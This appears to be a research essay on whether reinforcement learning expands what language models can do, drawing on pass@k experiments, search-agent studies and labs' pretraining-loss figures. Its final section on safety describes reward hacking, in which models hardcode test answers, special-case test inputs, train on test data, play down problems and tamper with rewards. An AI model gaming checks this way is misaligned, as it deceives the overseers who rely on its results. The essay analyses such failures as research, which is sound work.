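Sharpening the probabilities of complete answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model starts the problem about Beth's cookies with a vague opening 60% of the time, and this leads to one of six equally likely muddled answers. The other 40% of the time, it starts with a clear opening that always leads to the same correct solution. Squaring the token probabilities raises the vague opening from 60% to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers instead raises the correct solution from 40% to 73%, because each muddled answer had a probability of only 10%.

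Adding up the probabilities of all possible answers is infeasible, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, an old statistical method. It repeatedly proposes a change to the current draft and randomly accepts or rejects it, favoring drafts that are more likely under the model. Each decision depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, so the sum in their denominators cancels. The method's success rates were close to those of GRPO, and sometimes higher, without using a reward or changing the model.

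Much of what reinforcement learning adds to a model's first-attempt performance may therefore be recoverable from the base model's probabilities. One caveat in the essay is that the experiments relied heavily on Qwen2.5-style models, which sometimes behave unusually. The two methods could also reach the same score by solving different problems, and recovering the gains this way takes extra computation for every answer, whereas training is done once.

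### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would hit the right answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, while a model that always gave the same wrong answer never would. Guessing therefore raises the score of whichever model gives more varied answers, usually the base model. Wen and colleagues (2025) made this objection. According to Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work of this kind gives a more optimistic view of RLVR by using metrics that take the reasoning into account.

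To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems on which a model's accuracy was above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K there were 25 such problems for each model. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of them and the trained model to 23. On the AIME the base model had sound solutions to five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model to four out of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the GSM8K results, but the AIME numbers are too small to settle much. The programming results are better evidence against the objection, because luck matters much less there. Guessing probably exaggerates the base models' advantage in maths without accounting for all of it.

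### Longer training

Another reply was that researchers had stopped training too early. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve tasks its base model had failed. Verma describes the recipe as training for more steps on a broad mix of tasks and periodically resetting the reference model, which the policy is kept close to during training.

In October 2026, Yang compared 20 released models, including ProRL v2, with the models they were trained from. Yang measures newly solved problems with "reach", which is the trained model's average score on problems its starting model got wrong in all eight finished attempts, minus the starting model's average score on problems the trained model got wrong in all eight, both counted over the whole test set. The subtraction is needed because either model will miss some problems it can solve when it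 has only eight attempts. Across four sets of physics and maths problems, reach added at most 2.1 percentage points for any model, and it was only weakly correlated with the number of training steps (0.13). At its own token limit, ProRL v2's whole gain in physics came from finishing its answers more often.

Yang then followed up 121 cases, on physics problems, where only the model after reinforcement learning had succeeded:

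| Outcome of the check | Cases |
|---|---|
| The base model solved the problem within 56 more attempts | 87 |
| The difference disappeared when both models tried again | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| A real difference in physics | 3 |

In a separate check, language models compared right and wrong derivations on problems the base model sometimes solved. They identified 26 steps that determined whether a derivation was right, and each also appeared in at least one of the base model's other attempts.

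These results weigh against ProRL's claim but do not refute it. Yang tested only physics and maths, so gains on the other tasks in ProRL's training would not show up. The definition of an unsolved problem is also strict, because it excludes problems the base model never got right if some of its attempts were unfinished. Counting those problems would put ProRL v2's reach at 6.7 points. All 20 models had also started from ones that already reasoned at length, which probably left less for reinforcement learning to add.

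### When the starting model almost never succeeds

The dispute matters most for problems the base model almost never solves, where ordinary training stalls because every rollout in a group fails. In a controlled test using Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle games, a model got around this by learning a move from a few obstacles and then using it at another obstacle where it had never sampled that move.

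A handful of demonstrations can also get training started. Cai and colleagues worked with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured pass@256 on three maths tests. Ordinary RLVR changed the average by −0.5 points. They then tried a different procedure, in three rounds:

1. The model attempts each problem up to 256 times, and the researchers record when it first succeeds.
2. They choose ten problems that take it more than 32 attempts and ten that lie just beyond 256.
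3. A teacher model writes solutions to those 20 problems, and a short round of supervised fine-tuning introduces them.
4. GRPO continues on a range of problems matched to the model's current level.

Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models'. Each model received at most 60 teacher solutions, so reinforcement learning evidently produced a large gain from very few demonstrations. But the new ideas came at least partly from a demonstrator. The main comparison also changed which problems the model practised on, so the teacher may not account for the whole gain.

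In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned models on examples before using reinforcement learning. The models learned to write formal specifications in Lean, which state precisely what a correct program must output. The model writes each specification in two forms, a mathematical statement and a version the computer can run. Test cases can check whether the runnable version accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Before this training, a 9-billion-parameter model produced an acceptable specification within four attempts on 0.7% of test problems. After supervised fine-tuning on 19,500 examples and then reinforcement learning, it did so on 82.7%.

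Reinforcement learning raised this score above what fine-tuning alone achieved, both for this model and for one with 27 billion parameters. But a test with four attempts can't show whether the fine-tuned models would have solved the same problems in a few hundred attempts. The gain could come from solving problems more reliably, solving new ones, or both.

### Problems gained and problems lost

A model's pass@256 can fall even if the model learns to solve new problems, because the change in score reflects problems gained minus problems lost. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted the gains and losses separately.

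Their argument starts from how much a small rise in the success rate p adds to pass@k:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to p, the probability that a single sample is correct, is 256 when p is zero and less than a trillionth when p is 1/8. Training usually draws eight or sixteen rollouts per problem. If even one in eight succeeds, the estimated pass@256 is almost 100%, and further training on that problem cannot meaningfully raise it. But the update still concentrates probability on the solutions that turned up, at the expense of rarer ones that the model may need elsewhere. Judged by pass@256, most ordinary RLVR therefore overtrains on problems the model can already solve.

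The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems for 20 passes. After the fifth pass, accuracy kept rising on the training problems but had levelled off on new ones. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised average single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

One study followed 976 held-out problems, of which the base model had failed 265 in all 256 attempts. After two passes, the trained model could solve 70 of those 265. By the end of training it could solve 38 of the 265, but it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could.

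It is less clear how many of the 38 gains are real. A problem with a small, unchanged success rate can easily produce no correct answers in one batch of 256 attempts and one in the next. Of the 38 problems, 21 had only one success and just three had five or more. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a problem's success rate has not changed, there is only a 3% chance that five successes would all fall in the later batch. But among hundreds of problems, a few such cases should occur by luck. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has almost a 1% chance of scoring zero in one batch and five or more in the next. The evidence for the losses is stronger, because the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

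The researchers' experiment on the training itself avoids this difficulty. They drew eight rollouts for every problem and trained four models, each updated only on problems with one particular number of successes (zero, one, four or eight). The model trained only on problems with no successes ended with a higher pass@256 than the base model on both difficult tests. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop tended to grow with the number of successes.

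GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. Chen and colleagues skipped that subtraction and gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, so every update made the sampled mistakes less likely. Xiong and colleagues had found that single-attempt accuracy improved when they removed problems on which every rollout failed. That finding is compatible with Chen and colleagues' approach, because pushing a model away from its usual mistakes can widen its search without making any one attempt more reliable.

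The base model can fail all eight rollouts on a problem it is able to solve. If it has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, eight rollouts will all fail about 87% of the time. So the gain could come largely from problems that the base model already solved occasionally.

The researchers turned the finding into a method that puts most weight on problems with no successes and ignores any with four or more. It also gives successes less weight than failures, following Zhu and colleagues. Here are the results with 256 attempts:

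| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.2% | 78.5% | 80.9% | 53.3% |
| Plain policy gradient | 92.0% | 68.7% | 72.4% | 50.0% |
| Their method | 96.6% | 78.5% | 81.1% | 63.3% |

Single-attempt accuracy also rose by 2.5 to 12.7 points over the base model. The ten-point gain on the AIME amounts to three problems, and on the three larger tests the method prevented the loss without noticeably expanding the set of problems the base model could solve.

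Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, also traces the losses to problems whose correct solutions are common enough for the base model to find with many samples but too rare to appear reliably in a small group of rollouts. Zhou proposes sharpening the model only where the base model has produced enough correct solutions, and keeping it close to the base model's probabilities on riskier problems. Over three training runs, this did better than GRPO both with one attempt per problem and with many.

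In Verma's report on Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points on 30 maths problems and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem (20 solved versus 19). Verma gives this as evidence that reinforcement learning "sharpens" and "does not expand", and cancelled a longer training run because of it. The ten problems that the base model had failed all remained unsolved, which is more informative, but ten problems is a small sample. If reinforcement learning made a quarter of such problems solvable, a sample of ten would still show no gain about 6% of the time. Verma describes the result as decisive only for that training setup and notes that a recipe like ProRL's remains untested there.

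### Search agents

Yue and colleagues had suggested that interaction with an environment might give a different result. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a model that could search a small set of documents. They focused on whether the model could combine steps it could already carry out separately. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up the director and then search for that person. No number of single searches based on the question alone is enough, because the second search depends on the result of the first.

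The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through general fine-tuning, with instructions for the search tool in its prompt. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations. Another practised on the same 200 questions with GRPO, earning a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each question came with ten paragraphs to search, of which two held the relevant facts. The researchers then gave every model 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. These are the numbers solved at least once, out of 100 of each kind:

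| Kind of question | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Gained / lost by reinforcement learning relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

On the dependent questions, the base model scored 36.3% with one attempt and the reinforcement learning model scored 33.5%. The reinforcement learning model overtook it at around four attempts and its lead then grew, the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues had found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what an agent can do when a task needs several linked steps.

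The counts are too small to be strong evidence. If each question that only one model solved were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time (exact two-sided p ≈ 0.22). Pooling the two kinds of search question gives stronger evidence, with 10 gained and 2 lost (p ≈ 0.04), but the researchers' main claim rests on the dependent questions alone. Neither p-value accounts for variation between training runs.

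The evidence for an advantage over supervised fine-tuning is stronger. On the dependent questions, the reinforcement learning model solved nine that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved (p ≈ 0.02). The fine-tuned model solved three that the base model missed and missed seven that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.34).

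Zhai and colleagues attribute the 9-to-1 split to the difference between imitation and self-directed exploration, because both copies trained on the same questions. But they built the demonstrations from the dataset's annotations, which mark the paragraphs containing the answer, rather than from a capable agent's actual searches. The demonstrations therefore show a direct route to each answer, without the false starts or alternative queries that an agent needs when a search goes wrong. Reinforcement learning also used 16,000 attempts (ten passes over 200 questions, with eight rollouts per question in each pass), while imitation used only 200 demonstrations.

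The fine-tuned model's searches had become much less varied. In 64 attempts at a dependent question, it used about 15 different query sequences on average, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the reinforcement learning model. A model that repeats the same searches gains little from extra attempts. Varied demonstrations from a strong agent might have closed much of the gap, as they did in the comparisons on maths and card games.

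Zhai and colleagues found no sign that reinforcement learning produced a new kind of strategy. Both the base model and the reinforcement learning model stopped benefiting after two rounds of searching. When the reinforcement learning model answered correctly, its search queries were fairly predictable to the base model (perplexity 2.07), and its reasoning about the results was less so (3.08). When the researchers gave one model's search results to the other to reason about, the differences were within the noise. They attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning shifting probability towards strategies the base model already had, favouring those that tended to end in a correct answer.

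### Why "never" cannot be measured

After reinforcement learning, a model can solve new problems within 64 attempts even if training only made its existing strategies more likely. Zhai and colleagues formally define the capability boundary as the problems a model could solve given unlimited attempts. Reinforcement learning could hardly ever expand that boundary, because a language model gives every token a probability above zero and would eventually write any solution that fits within its length limit.

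Some samplers make solutions impossible even when the model gives them some probability. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens, which together make up about 5% of the probability at each step. A solution that depends on one of those tokens will never appear, so whether a problem is solvable depends partly on the sampling setting.

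With ordinary sampling, an experiment can only put a limit on the success rate. Setting the chance that all n attempts fail, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% gives the highest success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
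| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |

The base search agent could fail a question 64 times and still have a 1 in 25 chance of getting it right on each attempt. This is why Yang found that the base model could solve most of the problems that seemed solvable only after reinforcement learning when it had 56 attempts beyond the initial eight.

Reporting the ratio of the two models' success rates is more useful than claiming that the base model could never solve a problem. If a trained model solves a problem half the time and its base model fails 1,024 times in a row, the trained model is probably at least 170 times as likely to succeed. That claim doesn't depend on what "never" means, and it is much stronger than a claim based on a problem that went from no successes to one.

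### When reliability amounts to a new ability

How much such a ratio matters depends on whether the wrong answers can be filtered out. Someone with a good verifier can run the base model hundreds of times, discard the wrong answers and get almost everything that reinforcement learning would provide. For them, training that narrows the model's range does harm. Without a verifier, a user has to accept the first answer, so a correct solution among 255 wrong ones is no use to them.

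When a task has many steps, making each step more reliable can make the whole task achievable for the first time. Suppose a task has 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about once in 70,000 attempts, so it has a 1.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it finishes 60% of the time on the first attempt. The base model could already do each step most of the time, but the improvement on the whole task would pass any practical test for a new capability.

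Outcome-based reinforcement learning could not produce this improvement by training on the full task from the start, because nearly every group of rollouts would contain only failures. The model would first have to become reliable on shorter tasks and then carry that reliability over to the full task.

Repeated sampling can also raise the base model's success rate if someone can check each step as it happens. With four tries per step, the base model would get each step right 99.8% of the time and finish the task 92% of the time, which beats the trained model. Compiling a program gives that kind of feedback, and a failed attempt can be retried without harm. Many steps in longer tasks give no such feedback until the end, and some are irreversible, so an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account can't fix the mistake by sampling again.

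## Released models with similar pretraining and different amounts of reinforcement learning

Most experiments on what a base model can reach used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, because outsiders cannot retrain the leading labs' commercial models. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that allow a cruder comparison at the frontier. The figures show how well successive models predicted text after pretraining, which readers can compare with the finished models' test scores. If two models predicted text equally well but had very different test scores, the difference probably comes from what the lab did after pretraining, which includes reinforcement learning.

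### Pretraining loss and capability scores

Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

A capability index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, which puts models tested at different times on the same scale. The research organisation Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from nearly 40 benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 150.

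OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 on unseen code, which means it typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to OpenAI, which had published its own losses two weeks earlier. Each lab measures loss on its own code, so, as oaoage notes in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only trends can be compared between the two labs, not levels.

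### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan compared these losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index, which follows Epoch AI's method but adds Anthropic's own benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The numbers below come from a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and oaoage lists matching ones:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
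|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Their base models predicted code almost exactly as well as GPT-4o's, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability but barely changed loss.

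The GPT-4.5 row is the most informative. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so better pretraining did not make up for whatever further training o3 received. It also scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, so pretraining mattered too.

Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, which could distort comparisons between the two labs. Comparisons within OpenAI's models are more reliable, and they are consistent with Epoch AI's public index, which puts the first version of GPT-4o at 128.3, GPT-4.5 at 137.2, o1 at 142.3 and o3 at 146.8. The confidence interval for o3 starts at 143.9, well above the 139.3 where GPT-4.5's ends. The first gain in the Claude series is much less certain. The model known as Claude 3.6 Sonnet has a public score of 134.1 with an interval from 129.0 to 139.1, so it may be no better than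 its predecessor.

Routine improvements between releases can't account for the jump to o1. OpenAI updated GPT-4o twice in 2024, and its score on the public index rose from 128.3 in May to 128.9 in August and 129.8 in November. A month later, o1 scored 12 points higher. However, GPT-4.1, which was released two days before o3 and does not reason at length, scored 137.4, about halfway between the first GPT-4o and o3. Unless GPT-4.1 had better pretraining, something other than training for long reasoning raised scores by up to nine points.

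The pattern continues on a smaller scale in 2026. An unreleased Anthropic model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Claude Fable 5.2 had nearly the same loss, 0.237, and scored 179.4. Claude Opus 5.5 had a worse loss, 0.243, but also outscored the August model, with 177.4.

Two models with the same average loss can have very different chances of solving a hard problem, as discussed under coverage, so equal loss doesn't guarantee an equal starting point for reinforcement learning. If o1's base model was better suited to reasoning than GPT-4o's in a way that average loss on a body of code doesn't reveal, some of the 15-point gap is due to pretraining.

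Benchmarks mostly measure whether a model gets things right in one attempt or a few. Nobody outside OpenAI can draw a thousand answers from o3's base model to see how many of the same problems it would eventually solve. The jump from 127 to 149 is therefore strong evidence that training after pretraining makes models far more useful, but weak evidence about whether it lets them find solutions they couldn't find before.

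### Open-weight models at fixed perplexity

With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, outsiders can measure the base model directly. In November 2026 Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this for 19 reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a finished model's score on the public index from two things:

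$$\text{ECI}=a-b\,\ell+c\,t$$

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the base model's perplexity, adjusted to make models with different tokenizers comparable, and t is the finished model's release date in years. The coefficient of interest, c, estimates how much more capable models become each year when their base models predict text equally well.

When base models are equally good, the predicted score rises by 6.9 points for each year later a model is released (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), or about ten points for 18 months. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). Improvements that don't show up in perplexity therefore proceeded about 52% as fast as overall progress (95% interval 35% to 75%).

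Ivanov's formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and the estimate barely changes whether perplexity is measured on web pages, code or other text. That consistency also addresses a criticism of OpenAI's figures, that measuring loss on code makes recent models look better than they are because labs now train on more of it. All the test text dates from after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised it. Restricting the sample to one lab's models changes the estimate more, though 52% is still within the error bars.

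The regression covers only models that already reason at length, so it leaves out the one-time gain from learning to do so. That is probably why the closed models improved faster. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3 at almost constant loss, more than three times the rate Ivanov estimated. Ivanov isn't sure that the open-weight result applies to closed models.

Release date is also a very crude measure, because it stands in for everything that improved between January 2025 and July 2026 apart from next-token prediction. That includes reinforcement learning, but the regression has no variable for how much of it each model received.

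### When progress sped up

If reinforcement learning matters a lot, progress should have sped up when labs began using it on a large scale. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) put this to a harder test with four measures of capability. One was a mathematics index, which shows how such scales work. Each model i has an ability θ and each question j a difficulty b and a slope a, and the chance of a right answer is

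$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability is one unit higher answers correctly 73% of the time. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together lets a researcher compare models evaluated on different tests.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each predicted the later part. On three measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact rate.

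Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Progress did speed up on the other three measures, which rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning were responsible for the speedup. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

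In another analysis, however, Epoch AI estimates that progress became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It also finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024 in the length of task that models can complete half the time. Dates estimated from a handful of record-setting models are imprecise. The earlier date may reflect only that imprecision, or labs may have improved their training in other ways first.

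In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the acceleration in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept to their earlier pace until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor of about two. nostalgebraist suggests that both breaks may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. An industry-wide change such as better chips would be unlikely to produce two breaks a year apart. The rival explanation for Anthropic's break is that AI coding agents had begun to speed up its research. That could not explain OpenAI's break in 2024, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's loss figures do not fit the reinforcement learning explanation perfectly, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained several points at constant loss in February 2025, months before Anthropic's break.

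### Pretraining since early 2026

The losses of OpenAI's models up to the end of 2025 are consistent with nearly all the progress having come after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) interprets them this way in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, differ little in loss, but on the public index GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0.

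That account fails for 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and other researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll puts the factor between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. METR also sees a faster fall in Anthropic's losses in 2026, though the change is less distinct.

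OpenAI's newest models are built on much better base models, in addition to whatever reinforcement learning they received. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, which corresponds to a typical probability of 47% for the right token, up from 41% for o3.

Some of the flatness before 2026 may be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses don't correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well will have an 11% higher loss per token. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 1.01, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would look like a real improvement. OpenAI also says its set of test code is small. Neither problem would produce the gap between GPT-4o and o3, because that gap is in their index scores and their losses are nearly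 equal.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the flat stretch reflects one company's difficulties more than the limits of pretraining, and OpenAI's data from 2023 to 2025 exaggerate how much of progress in general came from reinforcement learning.

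Loss falls steeply, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own bends at the same point. Techkoll describes a research note in which three METR staff suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they answer. Both indices let models write at length, so getting better at using those tokens can raise scores even when the base model changes little. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way before 2026 and more through pretraining since. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR's notes receive less review than its reports.

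Pachocki (2026), the OpenAI chief scientist who published the losses, goes further than any of these interpretations. *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the various methods that labs use as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning let the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

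This is compatible with Kaplan's numbers. The 22-point gain at constant loss could come entirely from better use of abilities that base models of GPT-4o's generation already had. If so, it would be a frontier version of what Yue and colleagues found in small models. The two labs' scientists disagree partly about whether to credit the training stage that stores an ability or the one that makes it usable, which a benchmark score can't settle.

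### What more reinforcement learning compute buys

The loss curves don't show how much compute each lab used for reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot plot capability against it, and total training compute is no substitute. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, many of them far fewer, and that Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to better algorithms. Kaplan says that compute still matters a great deal, but that labs also use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

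Experiments on small models suggest that the returns from more reinforcement learning depend heavily on whether the model can still learn from its problems. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' study, extra passes over familiar maths problems added almost nothing to single-attempt accuracy, whereas Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' models learned a rare move when given a larger training budget. A lab that scales up reinforcement learning therefore also needs more suitable problems.

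A general argument holds that the method makes poor use of computation, because a pass/fail reward carries at most one bit however long the attempt was, while in pretraining every token carries information. With a loss of 0.904, a token of unseen code carries 0.904 / log 2, or about 1.3 bits on average:

| Tokens processed | Bits from reading code | Most bits from one scored attempt |
|---|---|---|
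| 1,000 | 1,300 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 13,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 130,000 | 1 |

The ratio gets worse as tasks get longer, and labs most want to train agents for long tasks. The model also has to write every token of an attempt, which is slower than reading existing text.

As with demonstrations, most of the bits in a long file describe details that don't affect success, so the comparison understates the contribution of reinforcement learning. The Qwen team's flagship model gained 15 percentage points on the AIME in only 170 steps of reinforcement learning.

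Still, training on a richer signal, when one is available, can take much less compute for the same gain. In the Qwen team's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student, reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score by 0.7 points per thousand GPU hours, while on-policy distillation, which scores every token, raised it by nearly 11. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

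Low efficiency also limits how long reinforcement learning alone can sustain the fast progress of the reasoning era. If a lab spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning, it can increase that tenfold and still have 90% left for everything else. A second tenfold increase would consume the whole budget, after which spending on reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the budget itself. Some of the rapid gains after September 2024 may have come from this one-time increase in reinforcement learning's share of the budget. Better algorithms and richer rewards could postpone the slowdown.

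### Other causes with the same effect

At least three other changes can raise a model's score while its pretraining loss stays the same. Epoch AI warns that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another.

Longer thinking is the most visible of these factors. The public score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a run that allowed 64,000 tokens of thinking, and those for o1 and o3 come from their "high" settings. Part of the gain at constant loss therefore comes from extra tokens that the user pays for with every question. But not all of that part should be excluded from the effect of reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn to use 64,000 tokens well, and reinforcement learning is one way to teach that.

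Better fine-tuning data can have a similar effect with no reinforcement learning on the model itself. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on long worked solutions, its MATH500 score rose from 77.8% to 95.1%. The base model was the same, so a comparison like Kaplan's would have shown a large jump with no difference in pretraining loss.

Those solutions came from a stronger model, so the example is also a case of distillation. In a regression like Ivanov's, a distilled model's gains count towards the 6.9 points a year just as gains from reinforcement learning do. Distillation is less likely to explain o1, since no earlier reasoning model had been released for OpenAI to copy, but an unreleased one may have existed.

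The labs could separate these causes by running the fair comparison described earlier on one of their own pretrained models. They would leave out demonstrations from models trained with reinforcement learning, and test the resulting models at several limits on how much they can think.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI saw groundbreaking mathematical results from a model with a loss of about 0.76, and a solution to a problem that nobody had solved cannot be a copy of a human demonstration. But the models behind the results of late 2026 combined much better pretraining with reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The results therefore show that such systems can exceed every human demonstrator, but not which of these three factors made it possible.

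## The safety arguments for avoiding reinforcement learning

The main safety argument against outcome-based reinforcement learning is that a system that can surpass every human demonstrator can also do harm in ways no human has demonstrated. Training strengthens whatever methods produce the rewarded outcome, whether or not the developers would approve of them, while imitation keeps a model close to things people have done.

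Suppose a lab wants a simulated body to walk. If the only reward is for distance, the body may learn to exploit a bug in the physics engine that flings it forward. If it learns from recordings of people walking, it will probably either walk or fall over while trying to walk.

In programming, a model can hack its reward by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. If it does this in 0.1% of attempts and solves the task honestly in 1%, about 9% of the rewarded attempts are cheats, because both kinds pass the tests. If the cheating rate stays the same on a harder task, but only 0.01% of attempts solve it honestly, 91% of the rewarded attempts are cheats. The share of cheating among successes is therefore likely to be highest on hard tasks, which are where labs most want reinforcement learning to work. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts has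 the same weakness, since it also selects by outcome.

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely hardcode the answers to test cases, train on test data and play down problems to score well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested how readily models learn such behaviour, using four games with built-in loopholes, such as letting models tamper with the reward or grade their own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

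### The case that imitating humans is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would let everyone die. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor copy of a human, and training discourages differences that are so easy to detect. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning far more dangerous, because they are trained to be competent rather than to resemble people. They want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators.

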